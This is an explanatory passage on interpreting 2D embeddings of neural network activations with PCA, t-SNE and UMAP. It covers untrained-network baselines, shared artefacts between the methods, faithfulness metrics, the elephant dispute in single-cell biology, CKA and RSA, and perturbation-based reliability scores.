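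*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) compares t-SNE pictures of a small classifier of cats and automobiles before and after training. The textbook describes the untrained network's picture as having no visible structure, while the trained network's picture has two clumps. But in the untrained picture, a dot's nearest neighbour belonged to the same class about 62% of the time, compared with 78% after training. If the classes are equally common, chance would give about 50%, so the untrained picture was already about 12 percentage points above chance, and the trained one was about 28 points above.

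*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports a larger comparison with untrained versions of 79 architectures. The trained models' activations predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognizing objects, with an average correlation of 0.355. The untrained networks' average was 0.162, nearly half as high.

In other cases, training changes most of the local structure. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) found an average overlap in local geometry of only 0.19 between pretrained and random networks, compared with about 0.54 between random networks from different families. Broad clusters could still survive, so comparison with a random network remains useful for large models.

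One untrained network may not be enough for comparison. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) built simplicial complexes, which are structures made of points, links and triangles, from the activations of small networks. For one architecture, the sizes of the complexes from untrained networks varied greatly with the random starting weights, and five of the twelve were larger than the complex from the corresponding trained network.

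An untrained network can also produce an orderly picture. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* includes an untrained model among its controls, on the expectation that it will show no structured path through the layers. But if the untrained model's updates are roughly perpendicular to one another, its PCA plot will still show an arch.

For language models, this comparison can also reveal some wording confounds. An untrained transformer tends to mix the random vectors of its input tokens, so prompts that share many words often lie close together. If harmful and harmless prompts already separate in the untrained model, their separation in the trained model's picture is weak evidence that the model represents harm. But an untrained model may miss a difference in tone that is spread over many different words, because its random vectors for related words are no more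 similar than those for unrelated words. Ruling out a difference in tone therefore still requires prompts with matched wording.

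## Does agreement between PCA, t-SNE and UMAP show that a pattern is real?

Researchers often plot the same activations with several methods and trust a pattern more if it appears in every picture. A reasonable argument for this is that the methods have different typical artefacts. PCA is a linear projection, and its typical artefact is a smooth curve. t-SNE and UMAP arrange points by their neighbours, and their typical artefact is a cluster that looks too compact or too separate. If a pattern appears in all three pictures, a quirk of any one method is unlikely to explain it.

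But agreement adds evidence only to the extent that the methods make their mistakes independently. Suppose each method shows a real pattern with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.3, and a researcher starts out thinking that the pattern is as likely to be real as false. If the methods err independently and all three show the pattern, the probability that it is real is

$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3+0.3^3}=\frac{0.512}{0.539}\approx95\%$$

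If the three methods always give the same answer, the second and third pictures add nothing, and the probability is $0.8/(0.8+0.3)\approx73\%$.

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how sensitive the argument is to shared mistakes. If the three methods are independent, agreement raises the probability that the pattern is real to 95%, and all three show a false pattern only 2.7% of the time. If they give one common answer in a tenth of cases and independent answers in the rest, that 2.7% doubles and the probability that the pattern is real falls to 91%. If they give a common answer in half of all cases, it falls to 80%.

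### Shared data and shared preprocessing

All three methods start from the same activations and usually compare them by Euclidean distance, so any confound in the prompts or dimension with very large values affects all three.

PCA, t-SNE and UMAP can also agree on a path that means nothing beyond the order of the data. For example, PCA draws a high-dimensional random walk as an arch, even though every step is random. Each position's nearest neighbours are the positions just before and after it, so t-SNE and UMAP build a chain-shaped neighbour graph and tend to draw it as a strand, perhaps with false breaks.

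Researchers often run PCA on the data before t-SNE or UMAP, in which case all three pictures miss whatever PCA discards. In *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (2020), for example, Böhm, Berens and Kobak used PCA to reduce each MNIST digit from 784 pixels to 50 numbers before running t-SNE and UMAP.

The PCA picture can contain much of the distance information that t-SNE and UMAP use. The average squared distance between two points is twice the total variance, so a component's share of the variance is also its share of the average squared distance. In the mouse-brain data of de Bodt and colleagues, the first two of the 50 components held 49.1% of the variance, so the PCA picture already showed about half of the average squared distance that t-SNE and UMAP worked from.

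### Starting positions

Modern versions of t-SNE often start from the PCA picture, shrunk to a tiny size. UMAP usually starts from Laplacian eigenmaps, which use eigenvectors of a matrix built from the neighbour graph as coordinates. Both methods then move the dots to reduce their loss, but distant groups affect each other's positions only weakly, so much of the initial broad arrangement can remain.

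UMAP has a reputation for preserving broad structure better than t-SNE. Damrich and Hamprecht report that Kobak and Linderman (2021) attributed this advantage to UMAP's more informative starting positions and showed that t-SNE captures more of the broad structure when it starts in a similar way. Böhm and colleagues gave both methods the same PCA start in most of their experiments, partly to align the pictures of each dataset. If PCA, t-SNE and UMAP all place legal texts on the left and medical texts on the right, t-SNE and UMAP may have kept the arrangement they started with.

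A simulation by Böhm and colleagues shows how much t-SNE's starting positions can matter. They sampled 1,000 points from each of 20 Gaussian clusters in 50 dimensions, with each cluster six standard deviations further along one axis than the last. From random starting positions, and without early exaggeration, standard t-SNE showed 20 clear clusters but lost their order. PCA would recover the order, because that axis holds about 96% of the variance. If t-SNE had started from the PCA picture and shown the clusters in order, much of that order would have come from the starting positions.

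Rerunning the method from random starting positions can show whether an arrangement depends on where the points start. But an arrangement that disappears in the rerun may still be real, as the order of the 20 clusters was.

De Bodt and colleagues warn that spectral methods such as Laplacian eigenmaps, like multidimensional scaling, can produce horseshoes with no scientific meaning. When PCA and UMAP pictures both contain an arch, they may not be independent evidence of a curve, because both arches may come from the order of the data, and UMAP's may already have been present in its starting positions.

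### Two members of one family

t-SNE and UMAP also share most of their mechanism. Let $w_{ij}$ be the affinity of two points in the data and $v_{ij}=(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}$ the affinity of their dots on the page. Apart from a constant factor, t-SNE moves dot $i$ in the direction

$$\sum_j w_{ij}v_{ij}(y_j-y_i)\;-\;r\sum_j v_{ij}^2(y_j-y_i), \qquad r=\frac{n}{\rho Z}$$

The first sum pulls the dot towards its neighbours, and the second pushes it away from all the other dots. $Z$ is the sum of $v_{ij}$ over all pairs. The exaggeration factor $\rho$ is 1 in standard t-SNE after the opening phase. Raising $\rho$ strengthens attraction relative to repulsion.

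Böhm and colleagues showed that UMAP follows the same formula with a different $r$, after two small simplifications that hardly changed its pictures. UMAP's published loss implies $r=1$, but its sampling makes the effective value far smaller. On MNIST, $r$ ended at about 0.01 for standard t-SNE and about 0.0001 for t-SNE with $\rho=4$. Böhm and colleagues also wrote a version of UMAP that computes the repulsion without sampling, and it resembled ordinary UMAP when $r$ was 0.0001.

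Böhm and colleagues then compared UMAP's pictures with t-SNE pictures made at many values of $\rho$, using distance correlation, a measure that reaches 1 when the distances in two pictures match perfectly. For each dataset, the best match scored above 0.94, and for most datasets it was between $\rho=4$ and $\rho=15$. Both methods started from the same PCA layout, but the conclusions were the same with their default starts. They caution that the measure depends heavily on where the clusters are placed in the picture. By eye, UMAP also looked much like t-SNE with about four times the usual attraction.

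t-SNE and UMAP also use nearly the same information. At the usual perplexity of 30, modern t-SNE programs link each point to its 90 nearest neighbours, which include the 15 that UMAP uses by default. When Böhm and colleagues replaced t-SNE's affinities on MNIST with equal weights for each point's 15 nearest neighbours, the picture was almost identical. UMAP's picture also changed little with equal weights.

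The t-SNE and UMAP pictures are therefore nearly two drawings of the same neighbour graph. If duplicates or a very large dimension have distorted the links, both pictures will contain the distortion. Their agreement also can't establish how far apart two clusters are, because t-SNE produces the same picture for an impostor dataset as for the original, and UMAP shows much the same clusters for both.

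Agreement between t-SNE and UMAP does show that a pattern persists when the strength of attraction changes, and some patterns don't. Standard t-SNE drew the ten MNIST digits as ten clusters with little space between them. With stronger attraction, at $\rho=4$, the digits 4, 7 and 9 formed one group and 3, 5 and 8 another. At $\rho=30$, all the clusters were connected. But a researcher can run this check with t-SNE alone by varying $\rho$.

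Most of the independent evidence must therefore come from PCA. If an empty gap separates two groups in a PCA picture, the gap is at least as wide in the data, so t-SNE and UMAP add little evidence that it is real. If PCA shows no gap, agreement between t-SNE and UMAP is not much stronger evidence than either picture alone.

### Neighbours that no flat picture can keep

Part of the difficulty comes from fitting the data onto a page. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) proved limits that apply to every method. They represent a dataset by a graph that links neighbouring points, and ask whether a picture can keep neighbours close and other points far apart. The strict version requires a distance $r$ such that linked points lie closer than $r$ and unlinked points lie at least $r$ apart.

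For almost all graphs of $n$ points, meeting this requirement in Euclidean space takes at least $n/15-1/4$ dimensions, or about 666 for 10,000 points. If any metric space is allowed, the number of dimensions still has to grow in proportion to $\log n$, even under looser versions of the requirement that let the two ranges of distance overlap.

A typical graph in this theorem links about half of all pairs of points, whereas neighbour graphs are sparse. Snoeck and colleagues also treat sparse graphs, and their argument can be illustrated in the plane with 10,000 points, each linked at random to 16 others. In nearly all such graphs, a path of at most 14 links connects any two points. Each link must be shorter than $r$ on the page, so all the dots lie within $14r$ of one another and fit in a square with sides of $14r$.

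That square can be divided into 400 smaller squares with sides of $0.7r$. The diagonal of a small square is about $0.99r$, so any two dots inside it are closer than $r$ and must be linked. Each point has only 16 neighbours, so a small square can hold at most 17 dots. The page can therefore hold at most $400\times17=6{,}800$ of the 10,000 dots.

Bergam and colleagues summarise the result as showing that any method with a fixed number of dimensions must misrepresent neighbours in "almost all inputs". That phrase refers to all possible graphs, not to the datasets people collect. Some graphs, such as chains and rings, are easy to draw. Two neighbours of the same point are rarely neighbours of each other in a sparse random graph, but they often are if activations lie near a smooth surface with few dimensions. Snoeck and colleagues leave open how well such data can be drawn, and what fraction of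 neighbourhoods a flat picture could keep if some errors were allowed.

The theorem concerns individual neighbours, and a picture can get many of these wrong and still show broad clusters correctly. On MNIST, Böhm and colleagues found that standard t-SNE kept 34% of each point's 15 nearest neighbours, and t-SNE with $\rho=4$ kept 12%. Both pictures still showed clusters of digits.

PCA, t-SNE and UMAP pictures of such data must all contain errors, but the theorem does not show whether the errors are the same in each. So it gives no reason to expect that keeping only the patterns most of the pictures share would remove the errors.

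### When the pictures disagree

A pattern that appears in only one picture may still be real. The PCA picture of the Wikipedia paragraphs, which captured 6.6% of the variance, showed a fuzzy cloud, but the same paragraphs formed many clusters in de Bodt and colleagues' t-SNE and UMAP pictures. These clusters matched topics such as video games and mathematics. UMAP separated the larger topics more clearly, while t-SNE brought out smaller ones, such as individual countries.

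PCA can miss such clusters because two directions can't separate many topics at once. Suppose a collection has 100 equally common topics whose centres are all equally far apart. The variance between the centres is spread evenly over 99 directions, and a PCA picture shows at most two of those directions, or about 2% of that variance. Topics that are well separated in the full space can easily overlap in the picture.

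The colours in the Wikipedia pictures are weaker evidence than they look. De Bodt and colleagues ran a clustering algorithm on the UMAP picture, coloured the points by cluster, and asked a language model to name each cluster. The colours are therefore bound to look tidy on the UMAP picture, and they stay together in the t-SNE picture partly because the two methods use similar neighbours. The match with topics is better evidence, since UMAP did not receive topic labels, but a language model asked to name a group of texts will usually find some theme. De Bodt and colleagues say the clusters serve only to annotate the picture and should not be used for further analysis.

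Sometimes PCA represents the data better than t-SNE and UMAP do. The same review plots the genomes of 3,450 people from 26 populations. PCA places people with mixed ancestry between the groups, while t-SNE and UMAP can place a child of parents from different continents inside one cluster. Both t-SNE and UMAP show the populations as separate clusters, and both exaggerate the separation.

De Bodt and colleagues recommend using several methods to explore data, because each may reveal something that the others hide. To test a hypothesis independently of the picture, researchers should usually run clustering, classification or regression on higher-dimensional data rather than on the two plotted coordinates. De Bodt and colleagues also ask researchers to report the range of methods and settings they tried. On this view, a second picture is useful mainly as a source of new hypotheses.

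### A case with several checks

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, checked a UMAP picture more thoroughly than most studies do. Their model was a small transformer with three million parameters and 16 attention heads, the separate units that make up its attention components. They plotted susceptibilities instead of activations. A token's susceptibility to a head measures whether the model gives that token a lower probability when changes to the head's weights make its predictions worse overall.

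Each token in its context therefore has a list of 16 numbers, one per head. Wang and colleagues applied UMAP to 260,000 of these lists and coloured the points by type of token. The result was a long, thin body with coloured stripes, which they call the "rainbow serpent". Spacing tokens (spaces, line breaks and similar) that follow other spacing tokens formed a protrusion, the "spacing fin".

They acknowledge that UMAP distorts data but argue that their patterns are "not illusions induced by the nature of UMAP", because the patterns are large and depend on which points are near one another. This argument alone is weak, because UMAP can exaggerate the gap around a cluster even when the points in it are true neighbours. The study's checks are more convincing, though they support some of its patterns better than others.

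In the first check, Wang and colleagues varied UMAP's number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and discarded any pattern that did not appear in every picture. They also varied how tightly the dots could pack. Varying the settings guards against clumps that appear only with few neighbours, and against choosing the most attractive setting. But every picture came from UMAP and the same kind of data.

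They also ran PCA, which supports the overall shape. The first component explained 95.2% of the variance and followed the serpent's length, and the second explained 2.6% and followed its width. The serpent is long and thin because the 16 numbers mostly rise and fall together.

The fin did not appear in the first three principal components. Wang and colleagues infer that it separates along the fourth or later components, which together hold only 1.6% of the variance. This suggests that UMAP made a small part of the variation conspicuous. It does not show that the fin is a false pattern, just as the PCA cloud did not show that the Wikipedia topics were false.

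Better evidence for the fin comes from the susceptibilities, measured without UMAP. Wang and colleagues grouped spacing tokens by how many other spacing tokens came before them, and the average susceptibilities changed as that number grew. This supports a gradual difference among spacing tokens, though not a separate group. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model counts spaces, but this result doesn't establish that. Long runs of spaces are common in code and may be easy to predict, so the heads could be responding to code or to predictability instead. They say they lack a full account of the mechanism.

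The evidence is strongest for the stripe of induction tokens, which complete a pair of tokens that appeared earlier in the text. As training went on, this stripe separated from the others and the serpent grew thicker. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second principal component's share of the variance among induction tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. Earlier research had found, without UMAP, that the heads that complete such pairs develop at about this time. The picture showed little sign of stripes at step 900, so the wording of the texts alone can't explain them.

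Wang and colleagues examined three more models trained from different initial weights and with the training data in a different order. All four models had a similar overall shape, with stripes and a fin, so these features are unlikely to be accidents of one training run. But the fin developed differently, with a group of spacing tokens breaking away from the body during training in only two of the four models. The models also shared an architecture, a tokenizer and a training distribution. Wang and colleagues note that the tokenizer, which leaves many spaces as separate tokens, probably makes the fin more prominent.

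### Repeating more than the picture

*Emblaze* (Sivaraman, Wu and Perer, 2022) describes a tool for comparing embeddings and lists reasons to compare them. Some comparisons change only the projection, by using a different method, a different perplexity or a new random start. Others change the representation, by using different input data, another layer or a model trained from new initial weights. The second group provides better replications because a false pattern has more chances to disappear.

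Rerunning t-SNE or UMAP from a new random start tests only whether a pattern depends on the path of the optimisation. Using new inputs also tests whether the pattern arose by chance in the sample, but only if the researcher defines the pattern before looking at the new data, for example as a gap between two labelled groups. Otherwise, t-SNE at a low perplexity will show clumps in every new sample of noise, and the clumps will look like a replication. Retraining the network tests whether the pattern was an accident of one training run. None of these repetitions removes a confound that recurs every time, such as a difference in length between two types of prompt.

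Retrained networks are harder to compare than new samples because their dimensions don't correspond. In Wang and colleagues' first model, the seventh and eighth heads in the second layer complete repeated pairs, but in their second model the first head in that layer does this. A researcher who matched heads by number could miss that the two models do the same thing. The usual solution is to run the same inputs through both networks and compare the relations between the inputs' activations.

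### Comparing networks in the full space

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares distances. For $n$ inputs, the researcher computes the distance $D^A_{ij}$ between the activations of inputs $i$ and $j$ in network A, and the corresponding distance $D^B_{ij}$ in network B. The score is the correlation between the two lists of distances, often a rank correlation, which uses only their order:

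$$\mathrm{RSA}=\mathrm{corr}\left(\{D^A_{ij}\}_{i<j},\;\{D^B_{ij}\}_{i<j}\right)$$

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares dot products. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two networks' activations, with one row per input and the mean subtracted from each column. In its linear form,

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Neither CKA nor RSA with Euclidean distance changes if we rotate one network's activations or multiply them all by a constant, and both methods work when the networks have different numbers of dimensions. They use the original activations, so they avoid the distortions of a 2D embedding, but they have failings of their own.

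CKA is too high when there are few inputs. If $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated noise with $d$ dimensions each, the score should be 0, but it comes out at about $d/(d+n)$:

| Inputs | CKA between unrelated noise in 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 |

The bias arises because CKA includes the dot product of each input with itself, which is large in both networks whatever they represent. The bias is smaller when most of the variance lies in a few directions, and corrected versions of the formula remove it. RSA avoids it because it only compares each input with other inputs.

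Dimensions with very large values can dominate CKA, as they do PCA. Suppose each of two networks has one dimension with a standard deviation of 100 and 4,095 with a standard deviation of 1. If the networks share only the large dimension and the rest are unrelated, CKA approaches 0.99996 as the number of inputs grows. If they share only the other 4,095, it approaches 0.00004.

The two measures can also give conflicting results. In the earlier example of two clusters with 500 points each, adding 99 to every squared distance keeps the distances in the same order, so RSA with a rank correlation gives a perfect score of 1 between the original and changed datasets. CKA gives only 0.47. Like t-SNE, RSA with a rank correlation can therefore miss differences in how strongly the clusters are separated.

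A high score may also reflect the inputs rather than anything the networks learned. Two untrained networks can resemble each other closely, so researchers need the score between untrained networks for comparison. The distances in RSA are also not independent observations, because 100 inputs produce 4,950 distances. Researchers can test the score more fairly by shuffling the order of the inputs in one network many times and recalculating the score each time.

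Even a sound score describes the whole set of inputs, not the pattern that prompted the comparison. If a cluster contains 1% of the inputs, only about 2% of all pairs link it to the rest, so it could vanish from a retrained network and barely change RSA. A better way to check one cluster is to define it in the first network, then compare the distances within it to its distances from other inputs in each retrained network.

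## How is the faithfulness of a 2D embedding measured?

RSA compares the distances in one network with those in another. We can also compare a picture with its data, by checking the distances or neighbours among the dots against those among the original activations. Each score measures how well the picture preserves one property of the data, and which method scores best depends largely on the property chosen.

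### Scores based on neighbours

The simplest score is the share of nearest neighbours that the picture preserves. Let $N_i^k$ be the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of activation $i$ in the original space, and $M_i^k$ the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of its dot on the page. Then

$$Q(k)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_i^k\cap M_i^k|}{k}$$

Dots placed at random score $k/(n-1)$ on average. For ten neighbours among 10,000 points that is 0.1%, so a score of 20% is far above chance. At $k=n-1$, every picture scores 1. De Bodt and colleagues therefore also use a rescaled version, which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect picture:

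$$R(k)=\frac{(n-1)\,Q(k)-k}{n-1-k}$$

Both versions treat all errors alike. A false neighbour costs the same whether it is really the eleventh nearest point or the nine-thousandth. Trustworthiness and continuity weigh each error by its size. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours, which are close on the page but not in the data:

$$T(k)=1-\frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_{i}\;\sum_{j\in M_i^k\setminus N_i^k}(r_{ij}-k)$$

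Here $r_{ij}$ is the rank of $j$ among the neighbours of $i$ in the original space, with rank 1 for the nearest. Continuity penalises missing neighbours, which are close in the original space but not in the embedding. It uses the same formula with the two sets exchanged and with ranks taken from the embedding. For $k$ below $n/2$, the constant in front makes the worst possible score 0.

### Scores based on distances

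Other scores compare the original distances $\delta_{ij}$ with the distances $d_{ij}$ on the page. Distance correlation here means the Pearson correlation between the two lists of distances, although statisticians also use the name for a different measure. A Shepard diagram plots $d_{ij}$ against $\delta_{ij}$ for every pair of points. If the picture keeps all distances up to a change of scale, the pairs fall on a straight line through the origin.

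Stress adds up the errors in distance. A common version is

$$\text{stress}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i<j}(\delta_{ij}-d_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i<j}\delta_{ij}^2}}$$

There are many other measures. *Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts* (2017) notes that each projection algorithm has its own definition of stress, given by the function it minimises. De Bodt and colleagues use a related measure called σ-distortion. They divide each $d_{ij}$ by $\delta_{ij}$, divide these ratios by their average, and take the variance, so 0 is the best score.

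### One picture, six points

Suppose six activations, A to F, lie around a closed loop. Each is 10 units from the next, except that F and A are 11 apart. For simplicity, we measure distances along the loop. Now suppose a 2D picture shows the loop cut between F and A and laid out as a straight line, with neighboring dots 10 apart. This is a small example of the false tears that t-SNE and UMAP can produce.

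With $k=2$, the four middle points keep both neighbours. The nearest neighbours of A are B and F, but on the page they are B and C. Those of F are E and A, but on the page they are E and D. So

$$Q(2)=\frac{4\times1+2\times\tfrac12}{6}\approx0.83$$

Chance is $2/5=0.4$, which gives a rescaled score of 0.72.

For trustworthiness, the false neighbour C is A's third nearest point in the original space, one place beyond A's two true neighbours, and D is likewise F's third nearest. The penalties add up to 2. For continuity, F ranks fifth among A's neighbours in the picture, three places too low, and A ranks fifth among F's, so the penalties add up to 6. The constant is $2/(6\times2\times5)=1/30$, so trustworthiness is $1-2/30\approx0.93$ and continuity is $1-6/30=0.80$. A tear lowers continuity more than trustworthiness. The reverse tends to hold when a picture places distant points on top of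 one another, as PCA often does.

The picture gets 12 of the 15 distances exactly right. The other three are 50 instead of 11 for A and F, and 40 instead of 21 for both A–E and B–F. These errors give

$$\text{stress}=\sqrt{\frac{39^2+19^2+19^2}{5{,}803}}\approx0.62$$

and a distance correlation of only 0.47. If we shrink the picture by a third, stress falls to 0.43 although the shape is the same. The other scores don't change.

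### Why the values are hard to interpret

A trustworthiness of 0.93 sounds better than it is. When $k$ is small compared with $n$, randomly placed dots score about 0.5, so half the scale lies below chance. The measure is also forgiving. Take 10,000 points and $k=10$, and suppose that every neighbour on the page is false but is really about the 500th nearest point. The picture keeps none of the true neighbours, yet its trustworthiness is

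$$1-\frac{2\times490}{19{,}969}\approx0.95$$

That might be acceptable for finding clusters of several thousand points, but not for studying which individual texts a network treats as similar.

We also usually don't know the best score that any 2D embedding of the data could reach. De Bodt and colleagues say that, as a result, we often can't tell whether an embedding is good enough, and that the scores are more useful for comparing methods. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, ask what a stress of 0.2 means. They also ask whether the $k$ in trustworthiness should match t-SNE's perplexity or UMAP's number of neighbours, since the choice of $k$ can change the result.

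A score also depends on what counts as the original data. De Bodt and colleagues computed every score for the mouse brain data against the 50 components they had kept. These held 62.6% of the variance, so the rest could not affect any score. They still advise researchers to report a measure such as the share of neighbours preserved whenever a picture is important to an argument.

### Six methods on four datasets

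De Bodt and colleagues scored PCA, multidimensional scaling, t-SNE, UMAP and two methods designed mainly for continuous structure, Laplacian eigenmaps and PHATE. They used the mouse brain cells, human genomes and Wikipedia paragraphs already described, plus 20,272 cells from brain organoids (small, lab-grown clumps of brain tissue) of different ages. For the four better-known methods, the table shows the distance correlation and the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours that were preserved.

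| Dataset | Score | PCA | Multidimensional scaling | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse brain cells | Neighbours | 0.02 | 0.04 | **0.46** | 0.25 |
| | Distances | **0.92** | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Organoid cells | Neighbours | 0.02 | 0.04 | **0.38** | 0.21 |
| | Distances | 0.88 | **0.89** | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Human genomes | Neighbours | 0.04 | 0.04 | **0.20** | 0.14 |
| | Distances | **0.83** | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
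| Wikipedia paragraphs | Neighbours | 0.00 | 0.00 | **0.26** | 0.08 |
| | Distances | 0.32 | **0.63** | 0.27 | 0.23 |

t-SNE kept the most neighbours on every dataset, and either PCA or multidimensional scaling had the highest distance correlation. Laplacian eigenmaps and PHATE led on neither score, although on the organoid cells, which change gradually with age, both had higher distance correlations than t-SNE and UMAP.

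Whether PCA or t-SNE preserves distances better depends on the measure. On σ-distortion, which also compares distances, multidimensional scaling was best on all four datasets, but t-SNE beat PCA on each of them. On the mouse brain cells, for example, t-SNE scored 0.19 and PCA 0.34, where lower is better. PCA probably does worse because it draws some distant points almost on top of one another. The ratio of their distance in the picture to their original distance is then nearly zero, which affects σ-distortion more than correlation.

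The Wikipedia rows are the most relevant to language models, because a language model produced the vectors. Multidimensional scaling had by far the best distance correlation, 0.63, but its picture was even less useful than PCA's. UMAP's picture showed recognisable topics, but its correlation was 0.23 and it kept only 8% of the ten nearest neighbours. Although that is far above the roughly 0.002% expected by chance among 485,859 paragraphs, about nine of the ten dots nearest to a paragraph in the picture are not among its ten nearest paragraphs in the data.

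### What a good score cannot certify

Scores based on neighbours can't detect Bergam and colleagues' impostors, which are weakly clustered datasets with the same t-SNE pictures as strongly clustered ones. An impostor keeps the order of all the distances in the original dataset, so both datasets get the same scores for neighbour preservation, trustworthiness and continuity.

Distance correlation does little better. In the earlier example of two clusters, adding 99 to every squared distance changed the distances within and between clusters from 1 and 2 to 10 and 10.15. Each dataset has only two distinct distances, so one list is a linear function of the other, and both have the same correlation with any picture. With more varied distances, the correlations would differ slightly.

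Stress and σ-distortion do respond to the shift. A picture that drew every distance within a cluster as 1 and every distance between clusters as 2 would score 0 on both measures for the original data, though no flat picture could do this exactly for more than a few points. For the shifted data, with two large clusters of equal size, its stress would be 0.31 even at the best scale, and its σ-distortion would be 0.11. But 0.11 is also the lowest σ-distortion among the 24 pictures that de Bodt and colleagues scored, so a reader who knew only that number would think the picture excellent, although it shows a 1.5% gap between the two kinds of distance as a 100% gap.

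A Shepard diagram shows the problem if its horizontal axis starts at zero. All the pairs from the shifted data then fall in a thin strip between 10 and 10.15, while their distances in the 2D embedding range from 1 to 2. Plotting software often cuts the axis to fit the data, which would hide this.

### The elephant

Biologists, who use t-SNE and UMAP to picture the gene activity of individual cells, have disputed which score to use. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argued that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably causes significant distortion. In their view, this makes the pictures counter-productive even for exploration, and biologists should choose embeddings and features to suit a specific hypothesis. To show how arbitrary the pictures were, they fitted cells to the shape of an elephant and reported scores similar to those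 of t-SNE and UMAP.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied that this conclusion rested on "inadequate and limited metrics". They measured how well the pictures preserved neighbourhoods and cell classes, and concluded that t-SNE and UMAP can provide biologically relevant information. They agreed that neither method preserves the original distances.

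Whether PCA or t-SNE scores as more faithful can depend on the metric. In a review by de Bodt, Kobak and colleagues, t-SNE's picture of the mouse brain cells had about half the distance correlation of PCA's, but it kept 46% of the nearest neighbours, while PCA's kept 2%.

An arbitrary drawing can do well on a coarse score based on classes, but it is less likely to do well on neighbour preservation. Suppose a drawing gives each of 20 cell types, with 1,000 cells each, its own patch inside the outline of an elephant. Similar types get adjacent patches, and the cells are scattered at random within each patch. The distances between types could be roughly right, but the drawing would keep only about 1% of each cell's ten nearest neighbours, because its neighbours in the drawing are a near-random ten of the other 999 cells of its type. A score based on classes would not detect this, because the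 classes were used to make the drawing.

If an arbitrary shape such as the elephant can match t-SNE on some score, that score can't establish that t-SNE's picture is faithful. The picture may still be faithful in a way the score doesn't measure, and the evidence on neighbours favours Lause and colleagues. Their reply doesn't support reading distances between clusters off a t-SNE picture. The elephant shows why it is useful to score a deliberately bad picture of activations alongside the real one.

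### Where a picture fails

A single score doesn't show where a picture is good or bad, or why, as Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren (2020) point out in *t-viSNE*. Their tool for inspecting t-SNE pictures scores neighbour preservation for each point separately. It compares the point's neighbours in the original data with its neighbours in the picture using the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the fraction of neighbours in either set that appear in both. In the loop example, A and F would score 0.67 and the other points 0, which locates the tear.

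Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, go further and ask how each dot would move if its activation changed. PCA has a fixed formula that gives any new activation a place on the page. t-SNE and UMAP don't, because they place all the dots together. Liu and colleagues therefore define a leave-one-out map. They add a new point $x$ to the data, freeze all the existing dots, and find the position $y$ on the page that minimises the part of the loss involving the new point:

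$$f(x)=\arg\min_y L(y;x)$$

This approximates what the method would do with $x$ only if adding one point barely moves the other dots. In their tests, adding a point changed the layout by 4% to 7% with 1,000 points and by 3% to 4% with 5,000. But they started the second run from the finished layout of the first, which makes small changes more likely. In an experiment by Bergam and colleagues, adding one point at the mean of the data made two clusters vanish, so the assumption can fail badly.

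A small change in a data point can move it a long way in the embedding. Liu and colleagues sampled 500 points from two overlapping Gaussians and moved an extra point steadily from one centre to the other. Between 47% and 48% of the way, its position in the embedding jumped from one cluster to the other. They call this an overconfidence-inducing discontinuity, because points that belong about equally to both groups look like clear members of one.

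They also derived the reason for t-SNE. Suppose the two groups are far apart on the page, with centres at $\theta$ and $-\theta$, and a new point is slightly more similar to the first group, by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The force on its dot $y$ is then approximately proportional to

$$y_\parallel-y_\perp+\varepsilon\theta$$

where $y_\parallel$ is the part of $y$ along the line through the two centres and $y_\perp$ the part at right angles to it. The second term pulls the dot onto that line, while the first pushes it along the line and away from the middle. A dot in the middle is therefore like a ball on a saddle, and even a tiny $\varepsilon$ decides which way it rolls.

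Small perplexities cause a different problem, called fracture-inducing discontinuity. The loss then has many local minima, and points get stuck in them and form small false clusters throughout the embedding.

Liu and colleagues give each kind its own score. The perturbation score looks for points near an overconfident boundary. It shifts activation $x_i$ by a chosen length $\lambda$ along each of the first three principal components, in both directions, and records the largest movement of its dot:

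$$\max_{e\in\{\pm e_1,\pm e_2,\pm e_3\}}\lVert f_i(x_i+\lambda e)-y_i\rVert$$

Here $f_i$ is the map with all the dots except $i$ held fixed. The singularity score, which is used to find fractures, is the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at dot $i$. If this eigenvalue is small, the loss around the dot is almost flat in some direction, so a tiny change in the activation can move the dot a long way.

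The perturbation score may help with impostors if $\lambda$ is set to a fixed fraction of the typical distance between points. In the example with two clusters, an activation at its cluster's centre along the line between the clusters changes sides after moving 0.87 units towards the other cluster, in both the original and the shifted data. That is 87% of the distance between two points of the same cluster in the original data, but less than 9% in the shifted data. A relative $\lambda$ could therefore show that the gap in the shifted data is easy to cross. If $\lambda$ had the same absolute value for both datasets, the scores would be the same.

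### The test on an image network

Liu and colleagues tested the perturbation score on activations from ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They gave the classifier CIFAR-10 test photographs and close-up pictures of textures, which belong to none of the classes, and plotted the activations with t-SNE at a perplexity of 100. Some textures landed inside the compact clusters for deer, trucks and automobiles, where a viewer without labels would have taken them for members of those classes. In the original space, the activations for these textures resembled those for both CIFAR-10 images and other textures.

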